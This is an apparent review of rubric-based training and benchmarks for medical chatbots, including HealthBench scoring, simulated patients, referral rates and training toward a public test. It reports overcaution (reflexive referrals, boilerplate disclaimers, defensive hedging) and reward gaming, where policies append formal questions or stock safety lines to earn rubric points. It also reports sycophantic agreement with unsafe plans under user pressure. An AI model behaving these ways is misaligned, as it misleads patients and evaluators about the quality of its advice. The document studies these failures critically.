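### What the grader can't see in a single reply

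HealthBench grades a single reply, which ends the conversation. The grader can check whether the reply contains a question, but not what the parent would have answered or how that answer would have changed the advice. A criterion such as "Asks whether the child is passing urine" would therefore give the same credit for the two-year-old, where the question is valuable, as for the six-week-old, where it wastes time.

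Grading a single reply also penalizes a model for waiting for an answer. The first worked example used a rubric with 5 points for this question, 10 for the danger signs and 5 for advice on fluids. Three replies would score as follows.

| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Asks the question and waits | 0.25 |
| Gives the full advice without a question | 0.75 |
| Gives the full advice and adds the question at the end | 1.00 |

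Training on these scores would teach the policy to write a full answer and add a question as a formality. The question doesn't affect the advice above it, and a parent who has already read what to do may never reply. The third reply could still be the best one for an anxious parent who might close the app, because it gives the danger signs at once. But it would get the top score even if the right advice depended entirely on the parent's answer.

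Asking questions is also a safer way to earn points than adding facts, which may be wrong and incur a penalty. A question makes no claim that a fact checker could refute. A policy that can't predict which question the rubric rewards can ask several, unless the rubric penalises needless questions or the developer penalises length.

Repetitive rubrics make this worse. Wang and colleagues report that when DeepSeek-R1 wrote rubrics without seeing physicians' criteria as examples, it produced "Asks about the duration of symptoms" in identical words for many patients. About 1.3% of its criteria had a near-duplicate in another case, compared with 0.08% when it had the examples. Those shares are small, but a policy rewarded by the same criterion across patients can learn to ask about duration routinely without learning when it matters. The grader's marks are probably also least reliable for context-seeking,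 since the physicians who tested HealthBench's shared criteria disagreed about it most often.

### Higher context scores

Wang and colleagues trained a model that improved greatly on two HealthBench-Hard scores related to missing information, one for conversations in the context-seeking theme and one for criteria in the context-awareness axis.

| Training consultations | Context-seeking theme | Context-awareness axis |
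|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 0 |
| 2,082 | 37.8 | 16.8 |
| About 8,000 | 49.1 | 32.3 |
| 28,000 | 50.5 | 31.3 |

Neither measure counts questions. The theme score includes every criterion for the conversations in that theme, so a more complete or accurate answer can raise it. The score for emergency referrals also rose by 42 points, which suggests that much of the gain came from fuller answers. The axis is more specific, but it also covers how well an answer fits the user's role, region and earlier messages. Its starting value of 0 may stand for a negative score, in which case the true gain is larger than 31 points.

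Training on 28,000 consultations instead of about 8,000 raised the model's total score by 3.7 points, while the theme score rose by 1.4 and the axis score fell by 1.0. Differences of one point could be chance, but the results show no sign that the extra training helped the model handle missing information better.

The policy also never received answers to its questions during training. Software cut each existing consultation off at a point where the doctor would speak, the policy wrote the next message, and the grader scored it. The scores therefore show that the policy writes the kind of reply physicians' rubrics favour when information is missing, but not that it asks the most important questions or that its advice improves once it has the answers.

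### Practice on a simulated patient

During training, the policy needs someone to answer its questions. *Baichuan-M2* describes a patient simulator in which language models play a patient from a script. The medical part of the script comes from real, anonymized records and includes the main complaint and the patient's history. The other part describes personality and social background. For example, an extrovert asks about treatments unprompted, and a patient who is short of money resists expensive ones.

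Simulated patients can fail in ways that spoil the training:

- **They volunteer too much.** If the patient reveals the key symptom unprompted, the policy can reach the diagnosis without asking a good question.
- **They contradict the script.** The policy may then ask the right question, get a false answer and lose reward for its conclusion.
- **They end the conversation too early or can't end it.** The policy either misses the chance to ask or keeps talking after it has finished.

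Larger models stayed in character better but cost too much to run throughout training. Baichuan's developers instead divided the work among three components. One decides when the conversation is over, such as after the diagnosis, another writes the patient's replies, and a third checks them against the script for leaks and contradictions. The developers filtered out conversations that still became repetitive or too long, or in which the patient and doctor swapped roles.

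DeepSeek-V3 played the patient more convincingly when given a personality, but it also strayed from the medical record more often and revealed more private details irrelevant to the consultation. Baichuan reports that its own simulator kept to the facts much better when given a personality.

In training, the policy first talks with the simulated patient. Software then takes a slice of the conversation, the rubric generator writes criteria for that slice, and the policy writes the next reply for the grader to score. This improves on a fixed conversation because the policy sees answers to its earlier questions, and new criteria can check whether it uses them. But the reward still covers only the next reply, so a question earns nothing extra if it leads to the right diagnosis four turns later. The developers used short slices because errors build up over long simulated conversations, and they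 planned to extend the training to whole consultations.

On the full HealthBench, M2 scored 55.8 on the context-seeking theme and 48.0 on context awareness, the highest of the models its developers compared. But on HealthBench-Hard, Wang and colleagues measured it at 39.5 and 19.3, below their own much smaller model, which had never been trained with a patient who answered. M2's training with such a patient may have taught it skills that a test of single replies can't detect, but these scores are not evidence that it did.

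### Rewards for a whole consultation

For the next model, M3, Baichuan moved to longer consultations. The M2 simulator had become unstable when it played patients who took the lead, so the new simulated patients are passive and mainly respond to the policy. *Baichuan-M3* describes two modes. In 75% of training conversations, the consultation starts with no earlier dialogue, and the policy must elicit the patient's history. In the other 25%, the policy takes over after a scripted excerpt that ends with the patient interrupting, often with an anxious question about how serious the illness is. The policy must answer and then resume its own questions. The simulator doesn't see the excerpt, because it might copy the scripted patient's style and stop being passive.

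Passive simulated patients make training more stable, but they teach the policy that it must ask for nearly every fact. A real parent might volunteer half the history in the first message, misremember some of it, and lose patience after the tenth question.

The policy works through each case in four stages: it takes a history, lists possible diagnoses, suggests tests and gives a final diagnosis. Each stage has its own reward, so a poor choice of test doesn't reduce the reward for a good history. A case enters the training pool for the next stage only if its score reaches a threshold. This stops the policy from practising diagnosis on a bad history, but it probably also gives the policy little practice at noticing, late in a consultation, that an important fact is missing.

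When the developers used GRPO with one reward for the whole conversation, the rubric score rose steadily, but the policy asked more redundant questions. This makes sense if the reward depends partly on how much evidence the policy collects, because an extra question might collect more and carries no penalty. They then subtracted a penalty for repetition from the whole conversation's reward. Redundancy fell, but GPT-5's ratings of the conversation's logic also fell sharply. A penalty on the whole conversation discourages every question in it, including the good ones.

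Their solution was to penalise the particular exchange that contains the fault. Each exchange gets its own advantage, the number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (*γR* − *μ*) / *σ*.

*R* is the reward for the whole consultation, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards before any penalties. The factor *γ* is 1 for an exchange without faults, about 0.9 for a minor fault such as stiff wording, and about 0.1 for a serious one such as repeating a question. If an exchange has several faults, only the worst counts.

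Suppose four consultations with the same simulated patient receive rewards of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so *μ* is 0.65 and *σ* is about 0.11. The table shows the advantage of different exchanges in the best and worst consultations.

| Exchange | Best consultation (0.8) | Worst consultation (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | +1.34 | −1.34 |
| Stiff wording | +0.63 | −1.79 |
| Repeated question | −5.10 | −5.37 |

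Training now strongly discourages the repeated question while still encouraging the rest of the best consultation. Stiff wording matters little at first, but it matters more as the policy's consultations become more alike. If *σ* fell to 0.02, stiff wording in the best consultation would reduce the advantage by 4 instead of 0.7. The developers intend the policy to fix serious faults before it polishes its style. In their comparison, the method greatly reduced repetition and kept the conversation logical.

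However, the method is better at finding bad questions than at recognising valuable ones. In the best consultation, the question that revealed the child had stopped passing urine gets +1.34, but so does a pointless question about the family's pets, unless the checking model flags it. In the worst consultation, the same crucial question gets −1.34. Over thousands of cases, consultations that include crucial questions should tend to score higher, so the policy can still learn to ask them, but slowly and indirectly, because the method never compares the advice with and without the answer.

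### Comparisons with physicians

Baichuan also built the main test of M3's questioning, ScanBench, which has 303 cases from 12 hospital departments. Each case has a checklist of 20 to 35 facts that the history should cover, just over half of which are critical to the diagnosis or to ruling out a danger. The model interviews a simulated patient, GPT-4.1 checks which facts the interview covered, and the model then chooses tests and makes a diagnosis.

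M3 scored 74.9 for the interview, 12.4 points higher than the second-best model, GPT-5.2-High. It scored more than 20 points higher than the physicians, who were attending doctors from top-grade hospitals with at least five years' experience. M3's lead over the physicians was largest on questions about danger signs, where it scored 75.8 and they scored 40.1.

Gaps this large are unlikely to be chance, but they don't establish that M3 takes a better history than a doctor. The interview score measures coverage of a long checklist, and *Baichuan-M3* describes no deduction for unnecessary questions, although ScanBench does lower the score for unnecessary tests. A doctor who is confident after ten well-chosen questions and stops would score lower than a model that asks thirty. M3's score for exploring possible causes kept rising as its conversations went on, which is consistent with longer interviews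 scoring higher. M3 had also trained on simulated patients and clinical checklists from the same company, while the physicians were presumably new to the format.

M3 also scored highest on the final diagnosis, with 74.4. This score is more relevant to patients, but it doesn't isolate the value of the questions, because a model with more medical knowledge could make a better diagnosis from the same history. A fairer test would give M3's histories and the doctors' histories to the same diagnostician.

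On HealthBench, M3 improved on M2 especially in context-seeking and context awareness. The developers credit the consultation training. That may explain the gains, but M3 is also about seven times the size of M2, and the developers changed much of the rest of the training too.

In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI makes a similar claim about GPT-5.5 Instant, a far more widely used model that is available to free users. OpenAI says it fails to ask for necessary context less often than older models or physicians do. For the comparison, OpenAI had physicians write replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared those replies with the models', 3,500 responses in all.

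The post gives no failure rates, so the size of the difference is unknown. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* points out that OpenAI ran the tests itself and has not published the results for outside review. The set-up puts doctors at a disadvantage, because they normally ask a question, hear the answer and decide what to ask next, but here they had to write a reply to a conversation that would not continue. OpenAI also reports only missing questions, so a model that ended every reply with a plausible question would do well on that measure even if most of its questions were unnecessary.

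### Measuring whether a question helped

*MediQ* (2024) measures question-asking more directly, through interactive diagnosis. A model playing the doctor starts with only part of the patient's information. At each turn, it either asks the simulated patient another question or gives a final answer. Llama-3 and GPT-4 struggled to gather the information they needed. A system that estimated its own confidence more accurately did substantially better, so part of the skill is recognising when the available information isn't enough.

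*ALFA* (2025), a study of how to train models to ask good clinical questions, uses the same test to isolate the effect of the questions. An unchanged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decides when to stop and gives the final diagnosis. The researchers replace only the model that writes the questions, and allow up to 15 turns. If diagnostic accuracy rises by more than chance would explain, the better questions must be responsible. A rubric that checks whether a response contains a question can't provide this evidence.

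*KnowGuard* (2025) points out a weakness in this approach. Interactive tests mostly use multiple-choice answers, but real patients don't arrive with a list of options, and the options can hint to the model what to ask. *KnowGuard* introduces an open-ended test and a method in which the model searches a structured database of medical knowledge before deciding whether it has enough evidence to answer.

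Developers could turn the comparison in *ALFA* into a training reward. After the patient answers a question in a simulated consultation, the policy would generate its advice several times with the answer and several times without it. The reward for the question would be the improvement in the advice, minus a fixed penalty for asking. If the answer raised the share of correct decisions from 50% to 80% and the penalty was 5 percentage points, the reward would be 25 points. For the question about the six-week-old's urine, the reward would be −5, because the right advice is the same whatever the answer.

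This reward would need many more answers and grader decisions per question. It would also be only as good as the simulated patient, since a policy trained with one that answers accurately and patiently may learn to ask for details that a frightened parent can't supply.

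## Referral, disclaimers and hedging

A chatbot that lacks a fact can ask for it, refer the user to a professional, or qualify its advice. Doctors do all three, but a policy can learn to refer and hedge whether or not the case calls for it. The table distinguishes five kinds of cautious wording, with examples from invented replies to parents of young children.

| Behaviour | Example answer | What defines it |
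|---|---|---|
| Warranted referral | "A temperature of 39.2°C in a six-week-old needs urgent assessment. Take her to an emergency department now." | The facts of the case call for it |
| Reflexive referral | "Yes, she can go back to nursery, since she has been well for two days. Please see a doctor to be safe." | The model would add it whatever the case |
| Disclaimer | "I'm an AI, not a doctor, and this isn't medical advice." | It describes the model, not the patient |
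| Honest uncertainty | "I can't tell from a message whether this is a viral or a bacterial infection. She may need an examination or a test." | The doubt is real, and the answer explains where it comes from |
| Defensive hedging | "Small sips of water might possibly help some children, but every child is different." | It presents settled advice as doubtful |

The wording alone doesn't show whether a referral is reflexive. "Please see a doctor" is right for the six-week-old even if the model adds it to every reply. To find out, a researcher has to compare the model's answers to a case that needs a doctor and a similar one that doesn't. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tried a case of the second kind. The user had a small, deep wound from a softball bat and had heard that bats carry rabies. Gemini usually told the user to seek immediate medical attention because of the rabies risk,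 and Qwen answered similarly. GPT-5 explained that only the animal poses that risk. A deep wound may still need treatment, but not for rabies.

If a model hedges with "might" both on claims that are right half the time and on claims that are right 99% of the time, the word doesn't help the reader judge how reliable each claim is.

### Why a stock safety line pays

The policy has no access to the rubric when it adds or omits "See a doctor if you're worried", and the line's effect on the score varies. For example, out of 100 rubrics, 40 might give 5 points for the line, 10 might deduct 5 points because the case doesn't call for it, and 50 might have no relevant criterion.

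| Habit | Points over 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Never adds the line | 0 |
| Always adds the line | 150 |
| Adds it only where the rubric rewards it | 200 |

The policy can earn three quarters of the available points without learning to tell the cases apart. Earning the rest requires medical judgment, which a small model may not have. On the 50 questions without a relevant criterion, the line doesn't change the reward, so training doesn't remove it.

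Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a policy can meet criteria for safety disclaimers by appending boilerplate. By their count, these criteria carry 18.6% of HealthBench's weight. If one boilerplate line met a third of them, it would earn about 6 points out of 100. Many of the physicians' criteria name a specific danger sign, which a boilerplate line doesn't mention. A strict grader would therefore give no credit, but a lenient one might give credit just because the line is on the right topic.

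The usual methods for reducing padding have little effect on such a line. It makes no medical claim that a fact checker could refute. At 60 characters, it would lower the score by less than 0.2 points under HealthBench Professional's length adjustment.

Penalties for false claims can also encourage hedging, because "this could be bacterial" is almost always defensible, while "this is a bacterial infection" may be wrong. If the grader gives the vaguer sentence any credit, the policy gains by hedging even when the evidence supports a firm answer.

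### Criteria that punish needless caution

A rubric can also deduct points for excessive caution. A physician might deduct 6 points if the answer "sends the parent to an emergency department although the message describes no danger sign", or 4 if it "presents settled advice as uncertain". In the example above, suppose that 30 rubrics instead of 10 deducted points for a needless referral. Always adding the referral line would then earn only 50 points, while adding it only in the right cases would still earn 200, so most of the gain would come from telling the cases apart.

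HealthBench is better suited to this than many training sets because it has a larger share of absence criteria. Guo and colleagues also credit it with covering both over-triage and under-triage in emergencies.

Penalties for defensive hedging and needless referral are hard to grade. The grader has to determine whether the medical question is settled before marking a hedge as defensive, and assess the risk before marking a referral as needless. Physicians disagreed about a quarter of the time when they applied HealthBench's shared criteria on emergency referral. If one physician writes a heavy penalty for a referral that another would have made, training could lead the policy to omit warnings that patients need.

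A safer option is to reward details that a stock line can't supply. For example, "Take her to hospital if she has had no wet nappy for 8 hours" includes a sign, a place and a time limit. A policy must have learned something about dehydration to write it.

### Scores for referral and uncertainty

Wang and colleagues report HealthBench-Hard scores for emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty, two themes that concern caution. They call the second theme "hedging".

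| Training consultations | Emergency referrals | Responding under uncertainty | All themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 12.2 | 7.0 |
| 2,082 | 39.9 | 32.2 | 27.5 |
| About 8,000 | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.6 |
| 28,000 | 51.6 | 43.8 | 37.3 |

These scores measure how closely the answers match physicians' criteria, not how often the model refers or hedges. As with the context-seeking theme, better facts or clearer wording can also raise them. The model could have raised its referral score by referring more people, by referring fewer people who didn't need it, or by giving better directions to the same people.

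The uncertainty score rose by 31.6 points, about as much as the total score, so there is no sign that the policy learned anything specific to uncertainty. The emergency score rose by 42.3 points, well above the gain in the total. As with the total score, the measured gain was smaller when GPT-OSS-120B graded the test. After training on the 2,082 consultations, the emergency score rose by about 20 points with that grader, compared with about 31 with GPT-4.1.

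### How often chatbots refer

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 mental health cases, each in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. They paired each version with each of five questions, such as whether the model would recommend any medication, and sent every pairing to 41 models three times. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, recorded whether each of the 35,055 answers advised consulting a professional and whether it included a disclaimer.

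Overall, 85% of the answers included advice to consult a professional and 11% included a disclaimer. The advice appeared in 95% of answers to caregivers and patients and 66% of answers to clinicians, and disclaimers appeared in 14% and 6%, respectively.

The models differ widely, as this selection shows. All figures are percentages of answers.

| Model | Refers a clinician | Refers a patient | Disclaimer to a clinician | Disclaimer to a patient |
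|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 86 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 94 | 20 | 62 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 54 | 93 | 0 | 1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 93 | 99 | 16 | 50 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 51 | 62 | 0 | 1 |

Referral and disclaiming are evidently separate habits. GPT-5.6 Sol referred every patient to a professional and never added a disclaimer.

The judge's figure of 85% may be too high, since human coders who checked 200 answers found a referral in 74% of them. Two coders agreed on only 77% of the answers, so people also find it hard to decide what counts as advice to consult a professional.

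The figure is also a poor measure of reflexive referral, because referral is often the right advice in 17 of the 19 cases. Those 17 describe conditions such as depression or schizophrenia, severe enough that treatment is worth considering, and many of the treatments need a prescription. The other two cases describe ordinary stress and recent bereavement, where treatment is probably unnecessary, so the referral rate for those two alone would be a better guide.

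The gap between clinicians and everyone else suggests that models adapt to the reader rather than responding purely by reflex. But the clinician's version includes the diagnosis in all 17 cases that have one, while the caregiver's version includes it in 6 and the patient's in 7. Someone without a diagnosis has more reason to see a professional, so this difference may explain some of the gap.

Sometimes a referral seems to take the place of information. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the US regulator has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked what they would recommend, the models suggested the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to caregivers and 18% of answers to patients. When asked about medication, they suggested it in 91%, 83% and 79%. Most models could therefore tell patients about the drug but didn't mention it unless the question was about medication.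 Answers to caregivers and patients that mentioned the drug usually also mentioned a prescriber (191 of 265) and almost never gave a dose (4 of 265).

### The decline of disclaimers

Disclaimers used to be more common. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions based on real internet searches to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. They counted statements that the model isn't a medical professional or isn't qualified to give medical advice, but not advice to consult a doctor, so a model that refers every user could score zero.

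| Release year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The decline is less smooth than the yearly averages suggest. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a disclaimer rate of 57.2%. If the nine models from that year were weighted equally, the other eight averaged about 1.3%, so most models had almost stopped adding disclaimers a year before the average reached 1%.

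The 11% disclaimer rate that Flathers and colleagues found in 2026 is not evidence that disclaimers are returning. They asked only about mental health, the topic on which GPT-3.5 Turbo had added by far the most disclaimers. A few models also raise the average. Qwen 3.5 Plus, for example, adds a disclaimer to 91% of its answers, while 21 of the 41 models do so less than 2% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues consider the decline dangerous because readers can mistake fluent answers for a clinician's advice. They want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting it is the more useful part of the proposal, since an identical disclaimer in every answer can't warn anyone about a particular answer. The older models did this poorly. Across all years, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about managing symptoms but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies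 and 2.5% of those about the safety of medicines, where mistakes can be very serious.

### Low-risk questions

Current models show almost none of this caution on harmless questions. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reworded 60 low-risk questions into 4,320 English and Chinese prompts and gave them to five models. A judge model scored each answer from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on deflection (withholding information or sending the user elsewhere) and on the density of defensive disclaimers. Every model averaged between 1.000 and 1.002 on both scales, even though a third of the prompts included a remark that might have invited a disclaimer, such as "I know you are not a doctor, but".

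The contrast with the 85% referral rate is largely due to the questions. Many of Xu and colleagues' questions are about facts, such as the age limits for a vaccine or how an allergic reaction releases histamine, so there is no patient to refer. A full answer that ends with advice to see a doctor also may not count as deflection. Human raters agreed with the judge on all 230 answers they checked, but almost every score was 1, so they couldn't determine from this check whether the judge would detect a deflecting answer.

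The answers varied much more in completeness. When the prompt used less technical and less organised language, the models left out slightly more of the important content, a difference of about 0.12 points on a five-point scale. For questions like these, a user is more likely to get an incomplete answer than a refusal.

### Whether rubric training is responsible

The main papers on rubric training for health don't appear to report how often a model refers users or hedges before and after training. The claim that rubrics cause reflexive caution therefore rests on the incentives described above and on indirect evidence.

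Some of that evidence supports the claim. Baichuan's developers blamed fixed rubrics for their previous model's defensive stock phrases. Mahmoud and colleagues' policy met more presence criteria after training, but judges who couldn't see the rubric rated its answers no safer. The policy may have added safety lines without making its advice safer, or it may have added facts and left its safety advice unchanged.

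The decline in disclaimers isn't evidence either way. Sharma and colleagues collected their answers between February and April 2025, before OpenAI released HealthBench and Gunjal and colleagues published their method, so neither can explain the decline. The 2026 audit is inconclusive because large developers haven't disclosed which of their models were trained with health rubrics.

Any team that has saved its models' answers could easily test whether training makes referrals more selective or just more frequent. It would pair cases that need a doctor with similar cases that don't, then count referrals before and after training. If the rate rose from 60% to 95% in both groups, the model would have learned to refer more often regardless of need. If it rose to 95% in the first group and fell to 10% in the second, the model would have become better at recognizing which cases need a doctor.

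### Cautious words around unsafe advice

Counting referrals also fails to catch answers that recommend a doctor but still approve something dangerous. Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, tested 20 models on 600 conversations in which a user pushes an unsafe belief, for example that it is fine to take two products that both contain acetaminophen. The user asks once, then applies pressure over four more messages, citing personal experience, friends and family, and outside material before demanding agreement.

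A judge model labelled 50.5% of 240,000 answers as unsafe agreement, 29.2% as clearly safe and 20.3% as ambiguous. The models mostly gave safe advice at first and then abandoned it, with the share of unsafe replies rising from 5.9% after the first message to 75.7% after the last.

Many of the unsafe answers sounded careful because they mentioned a risk or recommended professional care, but they also gave conditional permission, reasoning about doses, or reasons to wait. Joy and Farhan give no rate for this pattern. They instructed the judge to count mixed answers as unsafe, so a more lenient rule would give a lower unsafe total. Their rule seems right for a patient, who will probably act on the permission.

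Ambiguous answers caused a related problem. When the user cited friends and family, unsafe agreement fell from 58.5% to 39.0%, but ambiguous answers rose from about 22% to 46.3%. Joy and Farhan argue that this isn't a recovery, because an answer that fails to reject a dangerous plan leaves the user free to continue. The benchmark includes only questions on which public health advice is clear, which means much of the ambiguity is defensive hedging when the user needed a clear rejection of the plan.

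A rubric can reward an answer that permits an unsafe plan but adds a warning. For example, "You can take both for a day or two, but see a doctor if you feel unwell" meets the criterion "Advises seeing a doctor if symptoms develop". To prevent this, the physician writing the rubric would have to add a separate criterion that penalizes permitting the plan, with enough weight to outweigh the credit for the warning.

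### The dispute over caution

Guo and colleagues argue that too much caution does harm, especially to people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Seeking reassurance can be part of their illness, and an answer that suggests another check-up or more symptom monitoring can reinforce it. They also list harms such as unnecessary tests, infections caught at clinics, and loss of trust that affects later decisions about care. They suspect that some of the caution protects companies from liability more than it protects users.

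In one example, doctors had examined a user's chest pain more than 20 times, found it benign and advised against seeking more reassurance. Gemini replied that it wasn't a medical professional and that the user should see a provider if worried. In another, a dog had passed close by and the user wasn't sure whether it had touched them. Gemini advised contacting medical authorities right away about rabies.

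Their measurements are only a demonstration. Two of the team, who have or have had OCD, wrote 21 questions from their own worries, and one of them labelled the answers from the chatbots' public websites in August 2025. By that person's labels, Gemini recommended an unnecessary medical visit in 11 answers, GPT-5 in 4 and Qwen in none. The researchers didn't test whether any model recommended too little care for real emergencies, so Qwen's result could reflect good judgment or a general tendency not to refer. They also didn't measure how the answers affected anyone's anxiety.

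Guo and colleagues reject the argument that excess caution is justified because a missed emergency does far more harm than a needless appointment. They consider this unfair to vulnerable people, and they add that a model can become less cautious with anxious users without becoming less safe for others. That is true only if the model can tell the cases apart, which they acknowledge by comparing the problem to a medical test. If a test separates sick from healthy people poorly, its users have to accept many false alarms to avoid missing disease. They accept some excess caution as a temporary compromise while models are limited.

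A rough calculation narrows the disagreement. If *B* is the benefit of referring someone who has an emergency and *C* is the harm of referring someone who doesn't, referral is worthwhile when the probability of an emergency is above *C* / (*B* + *C*). If *B* is 1,000 times *C*, the threshold is about 0.1%, so even a small chance of a heart attack justifies a visit. If a needless referral does ten times as much harm to an anxious person, the threshold rises to about 1%. New, severe chest pain would probably exceed both thresholds, and the passing dog would fall far below both.

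The serious harm from missed emergencies therefore supports a low threshold, but not referring everyone. The hard cases lie between the two thresholds, where the right advice depends on who is asking. *C* also rises if the nearest clinic is hours away.

Flathers and colleagues consider a compromise in which clinicians get detailed information and everyone else gets a referral, which is roughly how many models already behave. To offer this, a developer would need either a restricted service that verifies its users or a model that guesses users' backgrounds from their writing. Such guesses are easy to manipulate and could be unfair to people who write informally. Flathers and colleagues prefer giving everyone cautious information and frequently auditing what the models recommend.

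## Training toward a public benchmark

OpenAI published HealthBench's conversations and grading criteria, so developers can train on the same material they later use as a test. A model that scores higher may give better advice, or it may only have learned what the benchmark rewards. Which explanation is more likely depends partly on how its developers used the benchmark.

### Four uses of a benchmark in development

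The most misleading practice is to train on the test conversations. In the imitation pilot by Lyu and colleagues, the score rose by about 11 points on the training questions but showed no lasting improvement on other questions. None of the rubric-training studies covered so far reports testing its policy on conversations used to train it.

A more common approach is to train on some HealthBench conversations and test on others. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 and held back 1,000. Lan and colleagues split all 5,000 at random into 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Ye and colleagues trained on the 4,000 easier conversations and tested on HealthBench-Hard. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a study of the credit graders give for missing content, also trained on HealthBench and held back a test set.

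Developers can also create new rubrics in the benchmark's style. Wang and colleagues trained on consultations from other sources, but they had a model write the rubrics and gave it criteria from the 4,000 easier HealthBench conversations as examples.

Finally, developers can use benchmark scores to choose between models or settings. Wang and colleagues trained policies with rubrics written by five different models and compared the results. They apparently used HealthBench-Hard itself for this comparison, since the untrained model's scores match those reported for it on that benchmark. With one version of the test grader, the policies scored 21.3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro's rubrics, 20.3 with DeepSeek-R1's, 18.8 with GPT-OSS-120B's, 11.0 with GPT-5-Chat's and 10.0 with GPT-4.1's. They chose DeepSeek-R1, partly because its results are easier to reproduce.

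Choosing the best of several scores favours lucky ones. If the scores of five equally good systems differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, the highest would be about 1.2 points too high on average. Luck of that size could have decided the order of the top two rubric writers, but it can't explain the gap of nearly 8 points between the top three and the other two. The comparison may instead have favoured models whose criteria most resemble HealthBench's, not necessarily those with the best medical judgment.

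Lyu and colleagues took their training questions from elsewhere but also used HealthBench to make choices. They selected Qwen3-32B as the training grader because it agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.6% of 11,446 marks from HealthBench questions, almost as often as a model seven times its size. When they tested how many training questions a policy needs, they reported the best checkpoint of each run on HealthBench-Hard.

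### Why a held-out split is weak protection

Holding out the test conversations stops a policy from memorising their criteria. However, the same 262 physicians wrote the criteria for both the training and test conversations, so the policy can still learn the habits these physicians tend to reward.

Some identical criteria appear in both the training and test sets. HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria recur across 3,671 of its 5,000 conversations, so about 730 of the 1,000 test conversations in a random split would contain at least one. Each consensus criterion appears in more than 100 conversations on average, so the policy will almost certainly have trained on it. A split within the consensus subset, which the RubricsTree developers used, gives even less protection against this overlap because every conversation there has at least one of these criteria.

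Criteria for individual conversations also follow patterns. In a HealthBench conversation that Ye and colleagues reproduce, a French speaker with no doctor nearby asks whether a tetanus booster can wait, and an answer earns 8 points for clarifying where in the world the user lives. Fan and Yoon describe a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric for that question also requires the answer to ask for the patient's location. A policy that learns to ask about location from one conversation can earn points on the other without learning anything about tetanus or stents.

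The habit may still be useful, since medical advice differs between countries. But a gain from it is weak evidence that the policy's advice on stents has improved.

The choice of grader can weaken a split further. Lan and colleagues report that four Qwen3 models scored 1.1 to 2.6 points higher when trained on one HealthBench axis at a time than when trained on the combined score. They averaged each result over five training runs, which few other teams did. However, Qwen3-32B supplied the training rewards and apparently the test scores, and neither the split nor the five runs would remove an error that the grader makes in both training and testing. Their 4-billion-parameter model's score of 71.6 on the held-out conversations also can't be compared with the 52.9 that Lyu and colleagues' best 4-billion-parameter model scored on all of HealthBench with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

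### A model that passed o3 by grading itself

Ye and colleagues obtained the largest gain from training on part of HealthBench. They had Qwen3-32B grade its own answers to the 4,000 easier conversations, using criteria written by physicians and no stronger model as a grader. The model went through the conversations ten times, writing four answers to each conversation on every pass. With about 11 criteria per conversation, this required roughly 1.8 million grading decisions.

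GPT-4.1 then graded the results on HealthBench-Hard. The table includes a comparison run in which a fixed copy of Qwen3-32B did the grading, and two randomness settings for the self-grading model.

| Model | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 14.7 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 32 |
| Qwen3-32B, graded by a fixed copy | 44.6 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, self-graded, less random grading | 48.6 |
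| Qwen3-32B, self-graded, more random grading | 50.0 |

The method needs little enough computing power for many developers to copy it. Self-grading used 32 graphics processors instead of 64 and cut the time for each training step by 25% to 35%.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate HealthBench's ideal answers, but its HealthBench-Hard score fell from 19.9 to 0.04, measured with a different grader and no written reasoning. The model needed training against the rubric criteria to improve.

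During that training, the model's answers grew longer until they reached the limit of 6,144 tokens, after 700 to 800 of about 1,250 steps. The score continued to rise afterwards, so extra length can't explain the whole gain. The final model scored higher than the untrained model on 82.5% of the conversations. Completeness and context awareness improved greatly, but communication quality fell.

The tetanus conversation is an example of these changes. The untrained model's answer had four short sections and a summary. The trained model's answer had 15 numbered sections and stated its conclusion four times. It earned the 8 points for clarifying the user's location, although most of its practical details were for France and it invited the user to name their country and city only at the end. It also avoided a 6-point penalty that the untrained model's answer received for giving advice on boosters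 after an injury without naming the country where the advice applies.

The user mainly wanted to know whether the booster could wait. A table in the long answer marks the booster "urgent" for someone who has no injury but can't remember their last one. None of the three criteria that the researchers show for this conversation penalises that label.

### Three explanations and how to test them

Some of the gain could come from better medical advice. A policy can learn to state the medical facts in the criteria, but it receives only a score, so training can reinforce a fact only if it already appears in some of the policy's answers. Rubric training also barely changed medical exam scores in *ConRub-Med*. The policy therefore probably gained little new knowledge and became better at including facts it had already learned.

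Another explanation is that the model learned the house style of the physicians who wrote the test's criteria. Ye and colleagues also trained on 4,000 synthetic conversations modelled on the easier HealthBench ones, and the gain was smaller. They attribute the difference to the higher quality of the experts' data, which is plausible, but the experts' criteria also matched the test more closely because the same group of physicians had written both.

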